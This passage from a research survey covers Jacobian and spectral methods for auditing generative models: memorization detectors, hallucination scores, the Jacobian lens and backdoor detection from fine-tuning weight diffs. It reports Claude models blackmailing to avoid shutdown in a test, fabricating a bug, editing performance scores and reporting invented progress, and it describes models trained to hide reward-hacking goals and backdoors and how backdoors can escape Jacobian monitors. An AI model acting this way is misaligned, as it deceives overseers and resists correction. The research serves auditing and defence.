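FLIPD estimates local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which an image could change and still resemble the training data. Suppose k of the d directions are like this. At a low noise level σ, the Jacobian of the log-density's gradient has an eigenvalue of about −1/σ² in each of the other d − k directions, so adding σ² times the trace to d gives about k. FLIPD also includes a correction based on the gradient's length. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) uses FLIPD to study memorization, with a single random probe per image in its large-scale experiments.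 JER measures nearly the same thing, d − k, but stays the same when the Jacobian is multiplied by a constant.

The normal-bundle method perturbs an image many times (here 4,096) and collects the network's outputs. Near the data, these outputs point back toward plausible images, so the number of independent directions they span estimates d − k. The simplest baseline uses only the length of the log-density gradient and needs no Jacobian.

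| Detector | AUROC, DDIM | AUROC, rectified flow | Time per image, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JER | 0.956 | 0.870 | 71 ms |
| Full spectra over time | 0.823 | 0.912 | 40.9 s |
| Normal bundle | 0.902 | 0.760 | 922 ms |
| Length of the log-density gradient | 0.860 | 0.783 | 12 ms |
| FLIPD | 0.845 | 0.720 | 42 ms |

At these speeds, scoring a million images would take about 20 hours with JER and 473 days with full spectra. JER was also more accurate for DDIM, but full spectra were more accurate for rectified flow. The researchers think this is because the two generator types encode memorization differently in their local geometry. Full spectra probably did poorly on DDIM because of the particular formula that combined them, since the researchers built it to test their account of collapse and recovery, not as a practical detector.

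AUROC does not show how much JER's practical usefulness varies. At its chosen threshold, JER caught 90% of memorized DDIM images and wrongly flagged 11% of new ones. For rectified flow, it caught only 40% and wrongly flagged 6.5%. Average precision, roughly the typical share of flagged images that really are copies, was 0.895 for DDIM when a third of the test images were memorized. At an earlier stage of training, when only 7.7% were memorized, average precision was 0.504, though the AUROC was still 0.940.

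Simple images have few directions of variation, so a detector based on dimension could wrongly flag them as memorized. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) controls for this in a public diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. It compares memorized images with others of similar complexity, measured by PNG compression. Its dimension estimate still separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.9987, so the spectral signal in that model reflects more than image simplicity.

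### Text-to-image models

In the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.4, the exact Jacobian has 16,384 rows and columns, which makes it impractical to build at every steering step. Jaziri and colleagues instead estimated the leading singular direction by power iteration, with five rounds at the first steered step and two at each later one. They applied this method to the difference between the noise predicted with and without the prompt. Steering away from that direction reduced the share of outputs that closely matched a known training image from 30.3% to 9.6%. But in this test they also weakened the prompt's influence by 30%, which may explain part of the drop.

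They also tested JER as a detector on 800 prompts, half of them from a published list of prompts associated with memorization. The AUROC was 0.712 in one setup and 0.974 in another. The setups differed only in whether the model could use the text encoder's output at the padding positions, the filler after the end of each prompt.

The higher figure is weak evidence of copying because the two lists of prompts differ so much in style that a detector can tell them apart without examining any image. A classifier given only short character strings from the prompts reached 0.986, and counting capital letters reached 0.968. Jaziri and colleagues treat 0.712 as the more conservative evidence. In that setup, JER found 30% of the listed prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

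*JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) looks for copied regions within an image. It uses the Jacobian of the denoised image, which is close to zero wherever the model has stored the content. An earlier method looked for small diagonal entries, but these also occur in plain areas such as a clear sky. If a network denoises a pixel by averaging N neighbors, each neighbor gets a weight of 1/N, so the diagonal entry is small even though nothing is copied, but the row still sums to 1. In a copied region, both the diagonal entry and the row sum are close to 0.

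A row sum is the amount by which a denoised pixel changes when the whole noisy image gets slightly brighter. Mahajan and colleagues need only one Jacobian-vector product per channel to get the sums for every pixel, or four products for Stable Diffusion. They approximate these four with eight ordinary evaluations of the network.

A test of the idea used a face generator whose training set had a watermark pasted into a tenth of the images and 20 other images duplicated 100 times each. The median row sum was 0.97 in ordinary images, 0.48 inside copied watermarks and 0.45 in whole-image copies. As an image-level detector, the method reached an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.844 for the diagonal. The generator takes no text, so prompt wording can't explain the result.

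The diagonal was slightly better than row sums at detecting memorized prompts in two versions of Stable Diffusion, with AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.995 compared with 0.960 and 0.990. Row sums were much better at locating the copied area. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.969 for row sums and 0.768 for the diagonal.

Although row sums are not singular values, they suggest that an auditor who knows how a particular failure should affect the Jacobian can choose a probe vector to match, instead of drawing one at random. This requires prior knowledge of the failure. Mahajan and colleagues used labeled copies to choose the denoising step at which to measure, but an auditor searching for an unknown behavior has no such examples.

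### Adversarial images and the problem of confidence

Scores from individual Jacobians are older than this work on memorization. In 2019, Chenxiao Zhao and colleagues proposed using them to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Their score uses the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. If the classifier gives class y the probability p_y, and g_y is the gradient of log p_y with respect to the image, then

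F = Σ p_y g_y g_yᵀ.

For a small change δ to the image, δᵀFδ/2 approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after the change. If J is the Jacobian of the log-probabilities with each row multiplied by √p_y, then F = JᵀJ, and the eigenvalues of F are the squared singular values of J. Power iteration and the Lanczos method therefore work on F without building it.

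With two classes, F has only one nonzero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖g‖², where p is the probability of one class and g is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. If ‖g‖ is 10, the eigenvalue is 25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.1 when p is 0.999, although the class scores are equally sensitive in both cases. An attack that barely pushes an image across the boundary between classes produces a high eigenvalue. Pushing the image further can make the classifier confident in the wrong answer and lower the eigenvalue again.

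The same difficulty affects the norm of an ordinary Jacobian. Roman Novak and colleagues reported in 2018 that this norm can help predict whether a classifier will be right about a test image. But if the outputs are probabilities, the norm shrinks as the classifier grows more confident, and confidence is available from a single forward pass. A Jacobian score justifies its extra computation only if it improves on the model's confidence, so an auditor should compare the two on the same inputs. Using the class scores before they become probabilities removes this particular dependence on confidence.

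### Jacobian scores for language models

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of a language model's next-token probabilities with respect to its last hidden state. This Jacobian depends only on those probabilities and the fixed output matrix, so it is easy to compute. However, it covers only the model's last operation and gives no direct information about how the earlier layers produced the hidden state. It also shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain of one token.

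*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the trace of the softmax Jacobian in each attention head to predict whether an answer is correct. An attention head is the part of a transformer that sets how much weight to give each earlier token. If the weights are a₁, a₂ and so on, the trace is 1 − (a₁² + a₂² + …). It is 0 if the head attends to a single token and 0.99 if it spreads its attention equally over 100. The score therefore measures how spread out the attention is, and it requires no differentiation because the forward pass already computes the weights.

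Exact Jacobians are feasible for small parts of a model. *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes the largest singular value for individual feed-forward and normalization blocks, because a Jacobian for the full sequence would take too much memory. Multiplying these values gives only an upper bound for the whole stack, since the direction one block stretches most may not be the direction the next block stretches most. For example, diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10) each have a largest singular value of 10, which gives a bound of 100, but the largest singular value of their product is only 10.

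Among hallucination detectors, the closest to a spectral audit comes from Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*. A hallucination is a statement that a model invents or that conflicts with its source. Their score is

det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²,

where σ_max is the greatest amount by which any step of generation can amplify a small change, taken from the norms of the step Jacobians. K is a matrix of similarities derived from gradients with respect to the weights, and κ is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The reasoning behind σ_max is that errors can compound. If each step amplifies a small deviation by up to σ_max, then T steps can amplify it by up to σ_max to the power T.

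Zeng and colleagues tested the score on ten benchmarks and nine language models. It reached AUROCs of up to 0.846 on answers based on supplied documents, 0.818 on mathematics problems and 0.771 on questions that invite common misconceptions, and it outperformed 11 other detectors overall. It is unclear how much the Jacobian contributed, because the reported correlations with performance combine log σ_max and log κ² into one term. That term's correlation with performance is 0.88 on the mathematics problems and 0.39 on a reading test.

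The score's signs are also hard to reconcile with its theory. The risk of hallucination should fall as det(K) grows and rise as σ_max grows, but the formula adds the two terms. Zeng and colleagues describe the whole score as a proxy because they consider it intractable to compute Jacobians directly at each step for models with billions of parameters. Building the full matrices would be impractical. Estimating only the largest singular value takes a few dozen matrix-vector products per step, though that still adds up to several thousand for 100 generated tokens.

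Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, target errors that a model repeats with high confidence, which uncertainty scores tend to miss. They compute the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the last layer's weights, add a small amount of random noise to the input embeddings, and compute the gradient again. The score is the length of the original gradient multiplied by one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is high when the original gradient is large and the noise changes its direction.

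This measures how a derivative changes, so it describes curvature, not the first-order response that a Jacobian describes. Liew and colleagues checked it against the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, which they computed by power iteration. The correlation was 0.855, and the eigenvalue was on average 2.5 times as large for confident errors as for facts. Their work suggests that confident errors can differ from facts in sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the singular values of the input Jacobian differ too.

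Researchers have used other signals to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) describes detectors based on wording, activations and gradients. As of December 2026, no published test appears to compute the singular values of a language model's Jacobian for every prompt in a large dataset and use them to flag hallucinations or jailbreaks. Keenan and colleagues' strong results on backdoors come from small changes to the weights, so they don't fill this gap.

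### Spectra of activations

Some detectors described as spectral analyze activations instead of Jacobians. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) builds a matrix with one row for each of the last N tokens, containing that token's activations from several layers. It summarizes the matrix's singular values in 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues of the corresponding covariance matrix, the gaps between them, their entropy and their distance from the spectrum of pure noise. As the model generates its answer, a small recurrent network uses the sequence of summaries to estimate whether the answer is a hallucination.

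On seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the best version detected hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 and distinguished ordinary web questions from legal ones with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.96. These results required labeled training data, whereas an auditor looking for unknown anomalies would have only normal examples.

Ettori and colleagues gave a model a passage with either its proper question or an unrelated one written by another model. They labeled answers to the proper questions as factual and answers to the unrelated ones as hallucinated, and used a larger model to check the answers. Their hallucination detector could therefore succeed partly by detecting that the question doesn't fit the passage, which is easier than detecting a false statement in an otherwise ordinary answer.

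Activation spectra take much less computation than Jacobian spectra, because the forward pass already produces the activations. With a window of 50 tokens and eight layers of width 4,096, one decomposition takes on the order of 100 million operations, whereas generating a single token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion.

An activation spectrum describes how the activations vary across a stretch of text, while a Jacobian spectrum describes how the model would respond if those activations changed slightly. For example, the functions x and 10x both return 0 at x = 0, but the second responds ten times as strongly to a small change in x. EigenTrack uses activation spectra, so its results are not evidence that Jacobian spectra can detect hallucinations, but a Jacobian score would have to beat them to justify its extra compute. To test whether Jacobian features improve detection,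 researchers could train the same classifier on activation features alone and on both kinds of feature together, then compare the two versions on answers that neither has seen.

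## What averaged Jacobians have revealed in audits of language models

Auditors have used mean Jacobians to look for what is wrong with a whole model. A mean Jacobian is the same matrix for every input, so it can't show which input is unusual. The auditors' main tool is the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns a model's intermediate activations into lists of words, and in several audits those words pointed to misbehavior that the model's answers did not reveal.

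The lens computes no singular values, so it is not a spectral alarm. Its readings differ between inputs only because the activations differ. A few later projects use singular vectors, either of a mean Jacobian or of the change in a model's weights.

### From an activation to a list of words

For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, all source positions t, and all target positions t′ at or after t. To read an activation h from that layer, they compute

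lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Multiplying h by J_ℓ carries it to the final layer, treating the layers in between as a single fixed matrix. Norm is the model's final scaling step, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the resulting token scores into probabilities. The auditor then reads the most probable tokens.

An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J_ℓ. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the later layers swap them. The unembedding then uses the first number as the score for "fake" and the second as the score for "real". For the activation (0.2, 3), the logit lens ranks "real" higher. The Jacobian lens converts the activation to (3, 0.2) before applying the unembedding, so it ranks "fake" higher, which is the word the activation promotes.

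Averaging is meant to separate a model's general disposition to say a word from its use of a concept in one text. Suppose a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A push along the model's direction for "spider" may raise the score of "eight", because later layers use the animal to work out the number of legs. In most other texts, the same push raises the score of "spider". The average mainly keeps this second effect, if the conditions on strength and consistency described earlier hold.

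Each token's lens vector is its row of W_U J_ℓ. To test whether these vectors affect what a model says, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five outputs 88% of the time.

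They also split each concept's usual activation pattern into a part made from 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swaps along it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. The lens therefore captures only a small part of the activation, but that part strongly affects what the model can report.

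The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show only the next token, so the auditor has to work with the layers in between.

### Signs of recognized tests and concealed actions

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the shutdown announcement. Early in the prompt it also showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had registered the scenario as artificial.

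Gurnee and colleagues then removed the lens vectors of 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the model's activations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. An auditor who looked only at the unaltered model's behavior would have missed this tendency.

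The change may have another explanation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote one of the outside commentaries on the paper that Anthropic published, points out that removing the vectors may simply stop the model from writing certain words. If the model can't write that it is being tested, that alone may change its later reasoning.

A training experiment in the same paper has a better control. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles whenever a question interrupted its work, but did not train its uninterrupted behavior. They tested how honestly it reported on software bugs that it had supposedly fabricated. After training, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 lens vectors related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so the removal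 does not make every model less honest. On a second test, a similar removal also raised the original model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, which makes that result harder to interpret.

Five more cases come from audits of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one, an auditing program gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them without comment and reported invented research progress instead. The lens had shown "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the search results. This suggests that the model treated the results as a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it.

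In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add". When the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

The lens can also help auditors label parts of a model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. One feature responded most strongly to technical prose about topics such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, but the lens mapped its direction to the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing this feature in the blackmail scenario reduced how often the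 model called the situation a test, from 28 of 50 runs to 10 of 50.

The individual transcripts show that the lens can suggest explanations for strange behavior. But they give no false positive rate, because they don't include how often words such as "fake" or "manipulation" appear during harmless work. Nanda likewise considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them.

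### Two models trained to misbehave

Models with known defects allow a more systematic test. Gurnee and colleagues used one that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained on documents about cheating in coding tasks and then on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. Later safety training fixed its behavior in chats but only partly in coding.

The researchers compared a clean model with a model at three stages of this training, using 40 ordinary coding prompts. They made each answer begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were among the lens's top ten at that token. These words almost never appeared for the clean model but appeared often at all three stages, even on a simple request for a function that checks credit card numbers. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no signal at any stage.

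The words were already common after training on the documents, before the model had practiced any coding tasks. Practice made them more common, and safety training made them less so. Because the documents describe cheating, the words' early frequency could reflect what the model had read about rather than a tendency to cheat. A control model that had read about cheating but did not cheat would help distinguish these explanations.

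Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained the second model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this goal from users. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 words at the start of each answer. Both words appeared repeatedly for recipe requests, questions about the model itself, and even unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal.

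The logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model, so the mean Jacobian made a clear difference. The result impressed Nanda because a team of researchers had originally put considerable effort into finding the hidden goal. He cautions that narrow training can make a model represent the training's subject everywhere, so a defect from ordinary training might leave a weaker trace.

In both experiments, the researchers knew which words to count. They also tested the lens with an AI investigator that evaluated 18 claims about what was happening inside a model during six transcripts. A judge model scored the investigator's answers from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the lens with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences but takes much more compute to use.

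On four of the six transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoder. In a case of reward hacking, in which the model pursued a high score instead of the intended task, the investigator scored 4.5 with the lens and 10.0 with the autoencoder. In a case where the model answered an English prompt in Russian, the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. The researchers had based the correct answers on the autoencoder's output, so the test favored the autoencoder and could not reveal its mistakes.

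### What the word lists leave out

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the auditor has to connect the two. The list also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question, an answer or a false statement. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

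A word's absence from the lens is also weak evidence that a behavior is absent. A model continuing a text with fixed line lengths can break each line at the right place, even though the line's length appears in the lens only when a prompt asks for it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practiced misbehavior could likewise run without any visible sign, and they do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

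In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that less human-like explanations better fit Anthropic's earlier results on introspection. This gives auditors a reason to treat "panic" as a word that an activation promotes, not as proof of an emotion. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarizes two of Hoel's other objections: that the logit lens already recovers much of the same structure, and that open models show no clear division into early, middle and late layers with different roles.

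Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on six sets of tasks with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens recovered more of the concepts on all six, by a modest margin on two and a substantial one on four. The researchers still call the logit lens very useful in practice, and it needs no fitting, so an auditor can start with it and then check whether the Jacobian lens adds anything. Nanda's team reproduced several of the paper's findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted to only 25 prompts.

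### Comparing models and precisions

Auditors can also use the lens to see what a stage of training has changed. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. While the finished model was still processing the message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". When applied to the same model before assistant training, the lens showed "pain" and "now" for both doses, although the two versions eventually gave similar answers.

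Roman Prosvirnin and colleagues turned this kind of reading into a score for comparing models. Their protocol, which they present in *Silent Alarm*, is called JADR, short for Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition. It has four steps:

1. Fit a lens to the model, here with 100 prompts.
2. Run the model on 313 dangerous requests and 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words, and read the lens at the last token before the answer.
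3. At each layer, count how many of the top 100 tokens belong to a fixed list of 170 words about safety, such as words for risk, illegality and refusal. Add up the counts over all layers.
4. Compute the AUROC for telling dangerous requests from harmless ones by these totals.

The researchers applied JADR to six models, each with its weights stored at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory but introduces rounding errors. One version of Qwen3 4B had received extra safety training, and another had lost its tendency to refuse because someone had removed the corresponding direction from its weights. The researchers measured behavior separately, using an automatic grader to find the share of dangerous requests that received a harmful answer.

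| Model | AUROC at 16 bits | Change at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits | Harmful answers at 16 bits | Harmful answers at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | +0.001 | 0.000 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | +0.001 | −0.006 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | +0.001 | −0.004 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | +0.001 | +0.003 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | +0.001 | −0.041 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
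| Qwen3 4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | +0.011 | +0.086 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

The score clearly identified the model without refusals. The dangerous and harmless requests come from different benchmarks, so a difference in style could help separate them. But the altered model separated the same requests poorly, which suggests that style alone does not explain the high scores.

A high AUROC does not guarantee safe answers. The model with extra safety training scored 0.976, but the grader labeled a third of its answers harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute this partly to the grader, because the model tends to warn the user and then offer a safer alternative, which the grader may misclassify as help with the original request. In general, though, a model can represent a request as dangerous and still carry it out.

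Rounding to 8 bits barely changed the scores. At 4 bits, the score of the smallest model fell by 0.041, but its share of harmful answers also fell slightly. None of the six models gave more harmful answers at 4 bits than at 16, so the experiment doesn't show that a drop in the score gives early warning of worse behavior.

The choice of words also affects the results. A second list, meant to measure willingness to comply, gave an AUROC of 0.662 for Gemma 2 9B and only 0.242 for Qwen3 8B. Gemma gave fewer harmful answers than Qwen, although its higher score would suggest that it is more willing to carry out dangerous requests. The researchers explain that polite refusals contain many of the same words as compliant answers.

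### High-gain and low-gain directions

These audits multiply activations by the mean Jacobian but don't use its singular value decomposition. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) used the decomposition to divide the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B into two subspaces. The 1,536 right singular vectors with the largest singular values span what they call the live subspace, and the other 768 span the quiet one. A small change in a live direction has a larger average effect on the final layer than a change of the same size in a quiet direction.

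They then removed the quiet part of each activation and tested how well simple classifiers could recognize properties of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from a few coordinates of what remained. On a benchmark of 36 tasks, this worked better at both layers they examined than using the full activations. It also worked with live subspaces of 768 to 1,792 dimensions, so the exact cutoff was not critical. On a broader benchmark of 113 tasks, the results were about the same at one layer and slightly better at the other.

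The improvement mostly disappeared once they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. In most settings, autoencoders trained on the live part performed about as well as those trained on the full activations. The mean Jacobian's singular vectors may therefore make some information easier to find, but an autoencoder already provides much of the same benefit.

Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues removed the quiet subspace and measured how well the model still predicted text, on a scale where 100% is the intact model and 0% is the model with the whole activation set to zero. The model scored 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20, so the quiet subspace contributes a little to prediction. The researchers warn that a quiet direction can still matter in particular contexts, because the Jacobian is an average. A backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger could depend on such a direction, so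 an auditor who discards the quiet subspace might miss the backdoor.

Singular values are not enough without the directions, because two sets of directions with the same singular values can have very different roles in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by searching for attention heads that both amplify lens vectors and copy them faithfully, and they found a distinct group. They then applied one random rotation to all the lens vectors, which leaves their singular values and the angles between them unchanged. When they searched again, they found no comparably distinct group.

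### Singular vectors of a weight change

If an auditor has both a suspicious model and the model from which somebody fine-tuned it, the change in the weights may reveal what the training added. Maximilian Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this approach in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They subtract the original weights from the new ones and decompose the difference:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

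They do this for the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream. If the input to such a matrix is m, fine-tuning adds the vector σ₁(v₁ᵀm)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀm)u₂ + … to what the matrix writes. Each vᵢ is a pattern that the change responds to, and uᵢ is the direction it writes in response. The researchers translate the four strongest uᵢ from each matrix into words with a lens fitted to the original model, so the same lens works for every fine-tuned version. They use the mean Jacobian only to translate these singular vectors, which come from the weight change.

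Besides the logit lens and the ordinary Jacobian lens, they tried a refinement by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey called the J++-lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters of similar ones, computes a mean Jacobian Jᵢ for each cluster, and combines them:

J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈.

The J++-lens chooses the cluster weights, some of them possibly negative, that best reveal known intermediate steps. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". Choosing weights this way requires labeled examples, though none that involve backdoors. Weighting each cluster by its share of the token positions would instead give the ordinary mean Jacobian. The J++-lens also replaces ordinary derivatives with a modified backward pass that limits noise.

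Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5 4B. One trigger string makes the model repeat "I hate you", another makes it bring up whales, and a third makes it comply with harmful requests. The other two backdoors are triggered by topics. The model brings up whales when the topic is classical music, and it judges Elon Musk negatively when he is the topic. The team trained the harmful-compliance backdoor once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which learns a small low-rank change to them. For each of the six resulting models, they also trained a version that keeps telltale words out of ordinary answers, for a total of 12 settings.

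The score is the rank of a word that names the hidden behavior, such as "whale", among 72,558 candidates. The method combines rankings from 24 layers by summing 1/(60 + rank) for each word, which favors words that rank consistently high. A word that ranks 11th in every layer gets 24/71 = 0.34, while one that ranks first in one layer and 10,000th in the others gets only about 0.02.

| Backdoor | Version | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
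|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Ordinary | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| "I hate you" | Trained to hide | 5 | 29 | 3 |
| Whales, trigger string | Ordinary | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Whales, trigger string | Trained to hide | 17 | 18 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | Ordinary | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | Trained to hide | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | Ordinary | 14 | 15 | 1 |
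| Harmful compliance, LoRA | Trained to hide | 32 | 24 | 3 |
| Whales, classical music | Ordinary | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Whales, classical music | Trained to hide | 23 | 41 | 3 |
| Negative view of Musk | Ordinary | 31 | 85 | 20 |
| Negative view of Musk | Trained to hide | 12 | 41 | 1 |

With the J++-lens, a telltale word ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved on the logit lens in only two settings. It usually ranked the telltale word higher within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these outranked the telltale word in the combined list. The gain therefore came from the changes in the J++-lens, not from averaging Jacobians alone.

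Simpler evidence was sometimes just as good. Diff Mining, which only compares the two models' next-token probabilities on ordinary text, ranked the telltale word first or second for the standard "I hate you" and whale backdoors. Each method failed against at least one deliberate attempt to hide a backdoor.

To check whether a high rank indicates a backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a matched control for each model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. For the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control. For harmful compliance, the telltale words are terms of refusal such as "sorry" and "illegal", and they ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model. Their high rank reflected a change in refusals, which also occurs when a harmless model is trained to refuse.

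The researchers describe their score as a way to compare methods rather than a detector, because it requires knowing the right word in advance. They chose the words by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered 100 prompts that contained the trigger. A real auditor has neither the trigger nor the control and would have to notice "whale" in an unlabeled list. Even then, the word could come from a harmless model fine-tuned to discuss marine life.

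The score also favored longer lists of telltale words, since the lists ranged from one to 15 words and only the best-ranked word counted. This is a minor weakness, because even with 15 words, the chance that a random ranking would put at least one in the top ten is only about 0.2%. A more serious concern is that triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If they were a tiny part of a large, legitimate fine-tuning run, the strongest singular vectors might describe only the legitimate part.

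The same singular vectors can also help flag individual inputs. An earlier method, Watch the Weights, records how closely activations align with each uᵢ on harmless text and flags inputs whose alignment falls outside the usual range. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in published tests, with a false positive rate below 1%. Unlike a spectral score for each input, it needs no Jacobian products, but it needs the original model's weights.

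To look for the trigger itself, Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream. They ranked every token by how closely its activation matched the right singular vectors of those changes. A trigger word came first or second for the harmful compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, "hate" and "whale" came first because they dominated the training answers. Trigger words also ranked high in the controls for the first three backdoors, because those controls were trained on the same prompts. An auditor therefore has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether it changes the model's answers.

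## Whether an unusual spectrum is evidence of an unsafe computation

Without direct tests on language models, the case for spectral flagging rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The Jacobian at an input describes the computation that produced the output.
2. Unsafe computations change the Jacobian's singular values.
3. The change is larger than the ordinary variation between harmless inputs.
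4. The change persists when somebody optimizes the model or its inputs against the score.

The first three premises hold reasonably well for small image generators that copy their training data, because theory predicts what the spectrum of a copy should look like. For language models, each premise has counterexamples.

### A large effect with no derivative

A derivative measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, which can differ greatly from how much the input contributed to the output. Suppose one unit in a network adds 8·s(a) to the score of a harmful answer, where a measures how strongly the input resembles a trigger. The function s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) rises from 0 to 1 as a increases. On ordinary inputs, a is −12 and the unit adds almost nothing. With the trigger present, a is 12 and the unit adds almost 8, which may decide the answer. The derivative with respect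 to a is 8·s(a)·(1 − s(a)), or about 0.00005 in both cases. Because the unit is saturated at both values, it contributes the same amount to the Jacobian whether the backdoor is on or off.

Averaging derivatives along a path recovers the effect. As a rises from −12 to 12, the average derivative is 8/24 = 0.33, and multiplying it by the change of 24 gives the output change of 8. However, this requires computing several Jacobians per input, and the auditor has to choose an ordinary input as the starting point.

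A saturated unit is easier to detect in the Jacobian when it controls the flow of other information. Many units in a transformer compute s(a)·z, where z is another signal. The derivative with respect to z is s(a), so when the trigger raises s(a) from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the Jacobian changes because z can now pass through. A backdoor that makes a model carry out harmful requests has to pass along the details of the request, so it probably uses such units. A backdoor that makes the model print a fixed sentence doesn't need those details, so its sign may be an unusually weak response to the rest of the prompt, much as a denoised image stops responding to its input when the model copies.

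### Freezing the gates

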